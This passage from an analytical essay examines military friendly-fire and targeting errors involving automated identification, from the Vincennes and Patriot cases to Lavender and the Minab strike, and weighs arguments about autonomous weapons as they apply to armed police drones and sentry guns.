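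The stronger form of the worry is about how often people use a tool once they have it. New Orleans police had piloted drones in 2025 and sent them overwhelmingly to minor incidents, including a disturbance involving "the hot dog guy", according to flight logs reported by The Appeal. The police used those drones only to film. Marston says the school drones are meant for potentially lethal situations and wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight, but also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that pilots could use them if one of the students pulled a knife. That may be reasonable, since a knife can kill, but a student pulling a knife is much more common than a mass shooting, and a teacher on the spot might have talked the student into dropping it.

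A city or school could find out which effect is larger by recording the time between a pilot first seeing a person and first using force, how often pilots looked and did not use force, and how many uses of force were unrelated to a shooting. Florida's plan to measure response times would reward pilots only for being fast.

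## Learning from armed forces that relied on automatic identification

For decades, armed forces have fired at targets identified partly by machines, and they usually investigate their worst mistakes at length. Their inquiries draw on radar recordings and interviews, so they can often establish what was on each screen and when. But the forces normally investigate themselves, so their timelines are more trustworthy than their verdicts on blame.

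### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's fighter jets also used. US intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

The crew first detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before deciding to fire, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The captain, Will Rogers, knew of it for about four of those minutes. He was busy with the gunboats and had less than a minute to decide.

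The ship's radar and weapons-control system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, but the crew misidentified it. Warships send aircraft a coded radio signal and a transponder on board replies, a method called identification friend or foe. An operator received one reply in a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had to move the area he was querying by hand to follow the airliner, but he had left it over the airport, so the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground. The airliner remained labelled "F-14" even though he never received that code again.

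Shortly before Captain Rogers fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his display should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking his own display. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his crewmates. Three others on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of an attack rejects information that doesn't fit.

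The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a simpler explanation for at least one of the reports. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, and was told it was descending. But the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, which was descending. If this account is right, someone read accurate data for the wrong plane, and the interface deserves more blame than the 1988 inquiry gave it.

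The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* better information.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was diving may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing at five or six miles a minute and ignoring warnings. Crowe may be right, in which case the crew's initial label, "unidentified assumed hostile", mattered even more. It meant that the airliner's pilots had only a few minutes to show they were not a threat, over radio channels they may not have been monitoring.

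Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. The senior officers' large screen also couldn't show altitude in real time, and he recommended adding an indicator for "ascending" or "descending".

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire interceptors at them, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

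In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), which draws on Hawley's more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is far more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely.

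Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defense. The jet had not answered the friend-or-foe signal. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide.

Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference produced the track of a missile that didn't exist. A battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found the F-18.

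An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the shot. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he isn't a neutral witness, but an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriot missile batteries' friend-or-foe identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The batteries also shared too little information with other air defenses, and some had poor communications even with their own headquarters. Their procedures were largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This automation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine enemy missiles amid 41,000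 friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

The batteries engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, although many of the flights never came near a battery. But those two aircraft were 18% of the 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. That rate depends heavily on the base rate, so the same equipment would have looked much safer if friendly flights had been rarer or missiles more common.

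The crews were also poorly prepared to catch the errors. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in tracking everything else in the air. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, however its manual describes it. The Army has since added oversight and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it hasn't made the training much longer.

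### USS Gettysburg and friendly fire in 2026

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

The crew of USS Gettysburg had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels, who were attacking that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the friend-or-foe system was faulty and the sailors on watch didn't know it. This matters because the lack of a friendly signal is evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if the system would have detected that signal from a friendly one.

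Other checks were also weak. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network through which ships and jets share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and that observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed. After the first launch, somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but as at Kenwood, the correction didn't reach the people who needed it. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

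Investigators blamed the *Gettysburg*'s captain for the decision but also found failures at several other levels. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending. The Navy relieved the captain and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems, after finding that the friend-or-foe fault affected other ships. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions training, cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser but leaves out the faulty equipment, so anyone who read only the summary would think the crew alone had failed.

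Two friendly-fire cases from the 2026 war with Iran are weak evidence against automatic identification because the reports cited here don't describe what the attacking pilots' instruments showed. In March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM first blamed Kuwaiti air defenses in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), but the suspected shooter was a piloted Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. On December 4, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the military statement quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

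### Attacks too fast for a person to judge

The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets also engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Even Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each engagement. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles, but Hawley thinks the restriction made the units ineffective, because many missiles would have landed before anyone gave permission.

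Holding fire can be just as deadly at sea. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* while the ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then told captains in the Gulf that they didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing, and Rogers was following those rules a year later. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS *Gravely* destroyed a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. A missile flying at 600 miles per hour covers that distance in six seconds, which is too little time for a useful human review.

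These successes support automatic fire against fast missiles in areas that friendly aircraft avoid. The Tornado case shows how dangerous automatic fire can be where friendly aircraft are present.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". American missiles would arrive in about half an hour, and the leadership would need much of that time to decide how to respond.

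Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the glow of rocket engines.

In later interviews he gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and five made no sense to him. He was an engineer who knew that the system was new and had faults. The specialists who examined the satellite images couldn't see a missile, and ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, detected nothing. He said he had still thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

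His position also made doubt easier. He had to report an attack, but others decided whether to launch the Soviet Union's missiles. If he was wrong, the radars would detect the incoming missiles within minutes, and his superiors would still have some time to respond. An officer who fires the weapon himself has none of these advantages.

Doubting machines more is not enough. Petrov's best-known argument would have failed if the Americans had opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders, and the *Stark*'s crew also held their fire. The independent radars are a better model for a buyer than Petrov's intuition, because they would have exposed any mistake of his as well as the computer's. His superiors' reaction is also a warning, since they praised him at first but then reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the alarm.

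### The Kabul drone strike

On August 29, 2021, an American drone fired a missile at Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, in the courtyard of his home in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport. American forces had since received intelligence warnings of another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla.

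Ahmadi drove a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drones followed him for about eight hours. Analysts watched men load heavy containers of water into the car and mistook the containers for explosives. He stopped at the office of the American aid group that employed him, but analysts linked his movements to the Islamic State.

No automatic detector chose Ahmadi, so this case shows how human reviewers performed with good cameras and plenty of time. They failed because everything they saw was as consistent with an ordinary working day as with the briefing. More footage of the same car could make them more confident but no more likely to be right. Finding out who used the office would have tested the briefing.

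The military defended the strike for more than two weeks, until journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day. An Air Force inquiry then blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The inquiry also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though it considered the child easy to miss in real time. It recommended assigning someone in the control room to challenge the prevailing view.

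### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. The officers said Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point listed up to 37,000 people. After the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

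If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would remove only the women among them. The sources said the people listed by mistake included police officers, rescue workers and people who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. They also said commanders changed the score needed to count as a militant. That would change the error rate, so a figure from an earlier sample would no longer be valid.

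The Israeli military denied much of this. It told The Guardian that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts examined each target independently. Some of the disagreement may be about wording. A database that ranks people could officially be only a tool but in practice determine who is targeted if analysts have 20 seconds per target, so the time they actually spent matters more than what the system is called.

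Later findings support some of the worry. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and could increase the risk of unlawful attacks. In August 2025 The Guardian and the two Israeli outlets reported that a classified military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. These figures, which the military disputed, imply that about 17% of the dead were known fighters. They can't show how many people died because Lavender misidentified someone, since bombs also kill bystanders and the database may omit fighters whom nobody had identified.

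### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least 165 civilians died, many of them children, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. Two sources also told Reuters (2026) that outdated data may have been the cause, and a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

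The military used AI to select targets in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, helped identify targets and choose weapons. Their statements don't establish that the system selected the school as a target.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform correctly issued repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency". By contrast, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg report that an internal review found overreliance on AI. This was one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, old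 satellite images and staff cuts, although the headline mentions only AI.

Both accounts could be true. Software can produce targets faster than people can check them, and the Pentagon had drastically cut back the office meant to prevent such strikes. A warning to recheck a target is of little use if nobody has time to do it. Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and the review that Bloomberg described in September was also unreleased.

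### Guns on the Gaza and Korean borders

Israel began installing remotely operated machine guns in towers along the Gaza border in about 2008, under a Hebrew name that means "sees and shoots". Soldiers in control rooms, most of them young women, watched the cameras and could fire the guns with a commander's approval.

On October 7, 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns, cameras and communications towers along Israel's border fence with Gaza, and then broke through the fence. In the preceding months, lookouts watching the screens had reported Hamas fighters rehearsing attacks, but senior officers had dismissed the threat. The lookouts had judged the danger better than their commanders, so requiring a senior officer to approve alerts wouldn't have helped them.

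South Korea tested Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1 gun station along its border with North Korea. The station detects people with video and heat-sensing cameras and can demand a password through a loudspeaker. Accounts differ on whether it could fire by itself, though the manufacturer said a person had to approve each shot. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that its Super aEgis II gun could originally fire automatically. Customers asked for safeguards, so the company added a lock that a human operator has to open.

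An automatic gun could shoot someone who poses no threat even in the strip between the two Koreas, where almost nobody has an innocent reason to be. In 2012, a North Korean soldier crossed the strip undetected and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A better detector would have spotted him, and an automatic gun might then have killed him.

### Lasers near El Paso

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used a military laser near El Paso, Texas, against what it believed was a drug cartel's drone. An unnamed official told NPR that the object now appeared to be a shiny party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). A source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also said it was a balloon. The Trump administration publicly blamed a cartel drone.

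Later that month, the military used a laser about 50 miles away to shoot down a drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection itself, lawmakers said (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). What the operators saw and how long they had isn't public, so the cause could be the sensor, the software or the people. But a phone call between the agencies might have prevented the second incident.

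In September the military said that its laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone activity at the border fell by 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). These figures are evidence that the weapon can hit drones and may deter smugglers, but they don't measure how often the operators fire at something harmless.

### Comparing the causes

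These cases show where errors start, but they can't provide an error rate because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly holds its fire.

| Case | Where the error began | Time to decide | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Interface and the crew's expectations | Under a minute | The airliner's altitude, and the *Sides* captain's opinion |
| Patriot, 2003 | Sensors and software, then an order whose effect the officer misjudged | About a minute for the Tornado | Thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile |
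| Petrov, 1983 | Sensor | Minutes | Only five missiles, and none on radar |
| Kabul, 2021 | Briefing | Hours | An aid group's office, and a child on the video |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Faulty identification equipment and poor coordination | Not published | Friendly jets still in the air |
| Gaza lists, from 2023 | Data and threshold, if the officers are right | About 20 seconds, by choice | The army's own 10% error estimate |
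| Minab, 2026 | Old data | Not published | Warnings to recheck the intelligence |

A better sensor would have helped Petrov and the Patriot crews, but the crew of the *Vincennes* already had accurate data. A lack of time doesn't explain every case either. A crew facing an approaching missile has to decide before it arrives, whereas the 20 seconds in Gaza were a choice, if the officers' account is accurate. When a vendor says there is no time to check an alert, a buyer should ask whether the time limit comes from an attacker or from the vendor.

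Crews in several of these cases had good reason to expect an attack. A crew with such a reason should consider an attack more likely even before looking at the screen, but should count that reason only once. On the *Vincennes*, the crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 probably shaped how they read its altitude, and they then treated its supposed dive as further evidence that it was attacking.

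## Deciding which arguments about autonomous weapons hold for the police

Governments have argued for more than a decade about weapons that choose their own targets, and campaigners now apply the same arguments to the police. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) moves straight from the latest diplomatic talks on military weapons to the lack of American laws against armed police drones. He slightly overstates the gap, since North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, although it left less-lethal ones legal. A bigger problem is that war and policing differ so much that a sound argument about one can be weak when applied to the other.

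### The Pentagon's standard

The main American standard is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last published in 2023. It separates autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find possible targets, point them out and rank them, as long as the operator decides which to attack.

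An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a whole class, such as every tank of one model, is too broad. In policing, the man in a particular picture would be a specific target, while anyone holding a gun would be a class. A school drone that attacked anyone its software detected with a gun would therefore be autonomous under this definition, even if a pilot had launched it.

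Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase has no agreed meaning, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop," although many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version.

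The directive does require three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against very fast or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people.

The directive also covers non-lethal force, so it would apply to a military drone armed with pepper spray. But it binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it doesn't even cover the CIA, and it doesn't cover sheriffs or security companies either.

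The text may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered in June 2026 that it be updated within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to be public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon system should include the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. If police adopted that view, a gun-detecting camera that cues an armed drone would be part of the weapon, and a buyer would have to test the two together.

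Congress may also define "human judgment" more fully. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require a way to intervene, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and records of how the software selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee evidently sees these requirements as a way to use more autonomous weapons.

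### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Article 36, the British group that popularized the phrase, argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals does not have that control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

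- **Tracking.** The system's behavior must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a man's surrender is a reason not to shoot, the system must behave differently when he surrenders.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and understand that they are morally responsible for the result.

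Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and that approval doesn't guarantee that either is met. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand tracks the reason its designers cared about without anyone watching it. An operator who can't tell a surrender from a reach for a weapon adds nothing to tracking. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) also covers more than the moment of firing, including limits on a system's design and oversight throughout its life.

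The two conditions are harder to check than a rule requiring a person's approval, which is probably why laws tend to use the simpler rule.

### What diplomats decided in Geneva

The talks that Guariglia mentions took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, its members gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. But the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed.

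Whatever the experts write will not govern ordinary policing, because the convention deals with armed conflict. Its first article, as amended in 2001, excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A city therefore has no reason to wait for the experts before making its own rules.

### Whether machines identify targets better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for military autonomy in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that machines, though not perfect, could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened, angry and tired. This justifies autonomous fire only if machines make fewer mistakes than people about who is a lawful target, and if the decision should go to whichever makes fewer mistakes.

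Soldiers do make terrible mistakes with good information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and machine gunners all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorized the snipers and gunners to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have caught a contradiction, and that autonomous weapons may work in open sky or at sea. He still doesn't want them deciding whether to fire in a city street, where a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. His case shows the gap in Arkin's argument, because even if a machine would have judged the situation more accurately, it only needed to issue a warning, not control the guns.

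The claim about accuracy is much weaker for policing. A soldier's target is often lawful because of what it is, such as a tank, but police need to know what a person is about to do. Developers have few recordings of people about to attack to train on, though they have an almost unlimited supply of people merely holding something. They also can't easily check the results. Someone can inspect the wreck of a tank after a missile hits it, but if a machine shoots a man holding a rifle, nobody can find out whether he would have fired.

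A vendor could test its software on old recordings in which nobody intervened, but few of those recordings would show a real attack. Anyone who says that a machine judges human threats better than officers do should have to explain how they measured it.

A more modest version of Arkin's idea does apply to the police. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks a shot if it would break the rules. Similar software could stop a police drone from spraying when it detects a small child beside the target. It would only have to recognize a child, not an intention, and if it blocked the spray by mistake, officers would still have their other options. The danger is that operators will assume they have permission to spray whenever the software doesn't block it.

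### Machines that don't need to defend themselves

Arkin's second argument is that a robot can hold its fire at the risk of being destroyed, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. This depends on the owner being willing to lose the machine, and armed forces are not always willing. The Department of Defense does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships against incoming objects, so it evidently expects some machines to fire to protect other machines.

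The argument is stronger for the police, because a pilot who risks only a cheap drone has no reason to fire in self-defense.

Christof Heyns, the former UN investigator, drew a stricter conclusion in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016). He argued that people who keep meaningful control of a machine should meet a higher standard because they have more control over the force it uses. For example, an officer in a dark hallway may have an excuse for firing too early that a remote pilot at a desk would lack.

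Police chiefs who want remote force usually argue instead that it protects their officers. David Brown, who led the Dallas police in 2016, said that the alternatives to the bomb robot would have put officers in grave danger. William Scott, San Francisco's chief in 2022, defended armed robots as a last resort against mass violence. They have a strong case if someone has to stop a gunman by force and the only choice is who takes the risk.

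### Who answers for a wrongful death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers can't predict everything it will do and may have warned the buyer about its limits. The commander doesn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. This problem is known as the responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

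The natural reply is that a commander who sends out such a weapon is responsible for what it does, just as he is when he fires artillery shells that may miss. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors who defend military autonomy, added in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that putting individuals on trial is only one way to make armies obey the law, and that states can also be held responsible for what their forces do.

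Sparrow considered the first reply and thought it unfair to blame commanders for choices they couldn't control. But commanders do control whether to use the weapon. If they know from good tests how often it errs and still use it, they have accepted that risk on other people's behalf, and if nobody has tested it, using it is reckless. The gap is narrower than Sparrow thought, although there could still be one if a well-tested weapon did something that no reasonable test would have revealed.

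Police detectors in use today leave the decision about force to people, so Sparrow's argument doesn't yet apply to them directly. They have almost the opposite problem, because so many people are involved that each can blame someone else. At Kenwood High School, Omnilert could say the alert had been cancelled, the principal could say the message had gone unread, and the officers could say they had relied on what they were told.

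In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the system and those who built it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although confusing instruments or automation had helped cause those errors.

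A contract reviewer who has a few seconds for each clip could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely control. But operators are sometimes careless, and always blaming the system would excuse them. An investigator can tell carelessness from bad design by giving a dozen competent people who don't know the outcome the same screen, information and time that the reviewer had. If most of them make the same mistake, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

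This worry matters more in policing than in war. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), list the right to a remedy among those that autonomous weapons threaten, in peacetime as well as in war. People whom the police injure by mistake have more to lose when nobody can establish who was at fault, because they can often sue, while civilians injured in a lawful military attack seldom can. Police records like those the Senate committee wants from the military would be at least as useful to people injured by the police.

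### Killing by algorithm

Heyns also objected to autonomous killing even when the machine hits the right person. He argued that respect for human dignity requires somebody who can understand what it means to take a life to decide whether to take it. An algorithm can't understand this, and it reduces the person to data. The target also loses any hope that whoever holds the weapon will have a change of heart.

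The best reply is that war offers very little of this kind of dignity. An artillery crew never sees the people it kills, and a cruise missile can't decide to spare anyone. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that it makes little difference to victims' dignity whether a person or a machine selected them. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, insisting that humans do the killing would uphold a principle but let more civilians die.

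That reply is much weaker in a country at peace, because the police don't shell neighborhoods. They usually confront one person, whom they are supposed to warn and, if possible, arrest. They also have a duty to protect the suspect as a member of the public. Heyns concluded that fully autonomous weapons are even more worrying in policing than in war, and that they should have no role in policing.

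The 2025 Human Rights Watch report extends the concern to protests. People may stay away from a lawful march if armed machines are watching it, even if the machines never fire. A machine would also struggle to tell a peaceful marcher from a violent one.

Dignity is a strong reason against an automatic shot, but probably not an absolute one. If such a shot were the only way to save a hostage, many people would put the hostage's life ahead of the hostage-taker's claim to have a human decide. The objection also doesn't count directly against a drone whose human operator decides to use force, unless the operator sees so little that they are merely repeating the software's decision.

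### Attacks too fast to judge

Both sides in the military debate appeal to speed. Supporters argue that people are too slow to stop some attacks. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both can be right, because an incoming missile must be stopped before it hits, but there is usually no such deadline for bombing a list of buildings.

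Automatic fire is justified only if the attack would be over before a person could judge it, the machine can stop it in that time, and a mistaken shot would do less harm than waiting. Missile defense at sea can meet all three conditions. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised weapons is limited to much the same cases.

An attack on a school hardly ever meets the first two. Police machines can't stop a bullet in flight, so they can only prevent the next shot, and attacks usually last minutes. If an attack lasts two minutes and an operator takes three seconds to approve the use of force, the approval takes up 2.5% of the attack. If the operator takes 30 seconds, it takes up a quarter, and more people could die during that delay. The delay is a reason to give operators better cameras and more practice, because removing the operator would also remove the check on false alerts.

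The military argument does hold for some objects police face. If an explosive drone is diving at a stadium, recognizing it may be nearly enough to establish that it is a threat, and there may be no time for a person to decide. An automatic jammer could be reasonable there, but someone would still have to know where the drone would fall and whether a television company had permission to fly a drone there.

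### A gunman, a sentry and a drone

The Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to any of the owners in these three cases, but classifying their machines under it shows what a rule about human approval can fail to cover.

| Case | Who selects the target | Pentagon category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sent to a barricaded gunman | Officers at the scene | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| Gun that fires by itself at intruders | Software | Autonomous | Yes, because it targets people |
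| Drone that fires only after remote approval | Software suggests and an operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No |

Suppose a man has shot two people and is still firing from a house that police have surrounded. Witnesses have identified him, negotiators have tried to talk to him, and a named commander at the scene decides what to do. The main objections to autonomous weapons are weak here, and the police chiefs' case for using force through a remotely controlled robot is strongest. But the commander doesn't need a threat detector or for the robot to act autonomously. If the man stops firing, the robot also makes it easier to wait, since it can bring him a telephone. Approving a robot for this situation doesn't support using one against an unidentified person seen on camera.

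In April 2013, gunmen outside the fence of the Metcalf substation in California fired more than 100 rounds at its equipment and disabled 17 transformers. The shooting lasted about 19 minutes, long enough for a person to judge what was happening, so although an owner might argue that an automatic gun would have stopped the attack, the decision to fire could have been left to a person. An intruder inside the fence is more likely to be a copper thief than a saboteur.

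A nuclear plant is a harder case, because a successful attack could endanger a whole region. Even there, walls and guards delay attackers, and nearly everyone near the gun on an ordinary day is an employee. The sentry should be able to detect an intruder, shine a light on them and speak to them, but it shouldn't be able to fire unless a person who can tell what is going on authorizes it. The Pentagon's categories work well here, since they would at least require senior officials to review a gun that fires on its own.

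The categories work worst for a drone that waits for human approval. Suppose a plain-clothes officer with a pistol is moving through a school hallway towards a shooter. The drone's software draws a red box around the officer and labels it "armed". An operator in another state has four seconds to respond and presses "approve".

The case meets nearly every formal requirement. A trained person selected an individual target, could have refused, and left a record of the decision. Yet the system would have treated the officer and the attacker exactly the same way, so it fails the tracking condition. It probably fails the tracing condition too, because the operator didn't know what the software had missed, and the officials who bought the drone may never have learned how little the operator can see.

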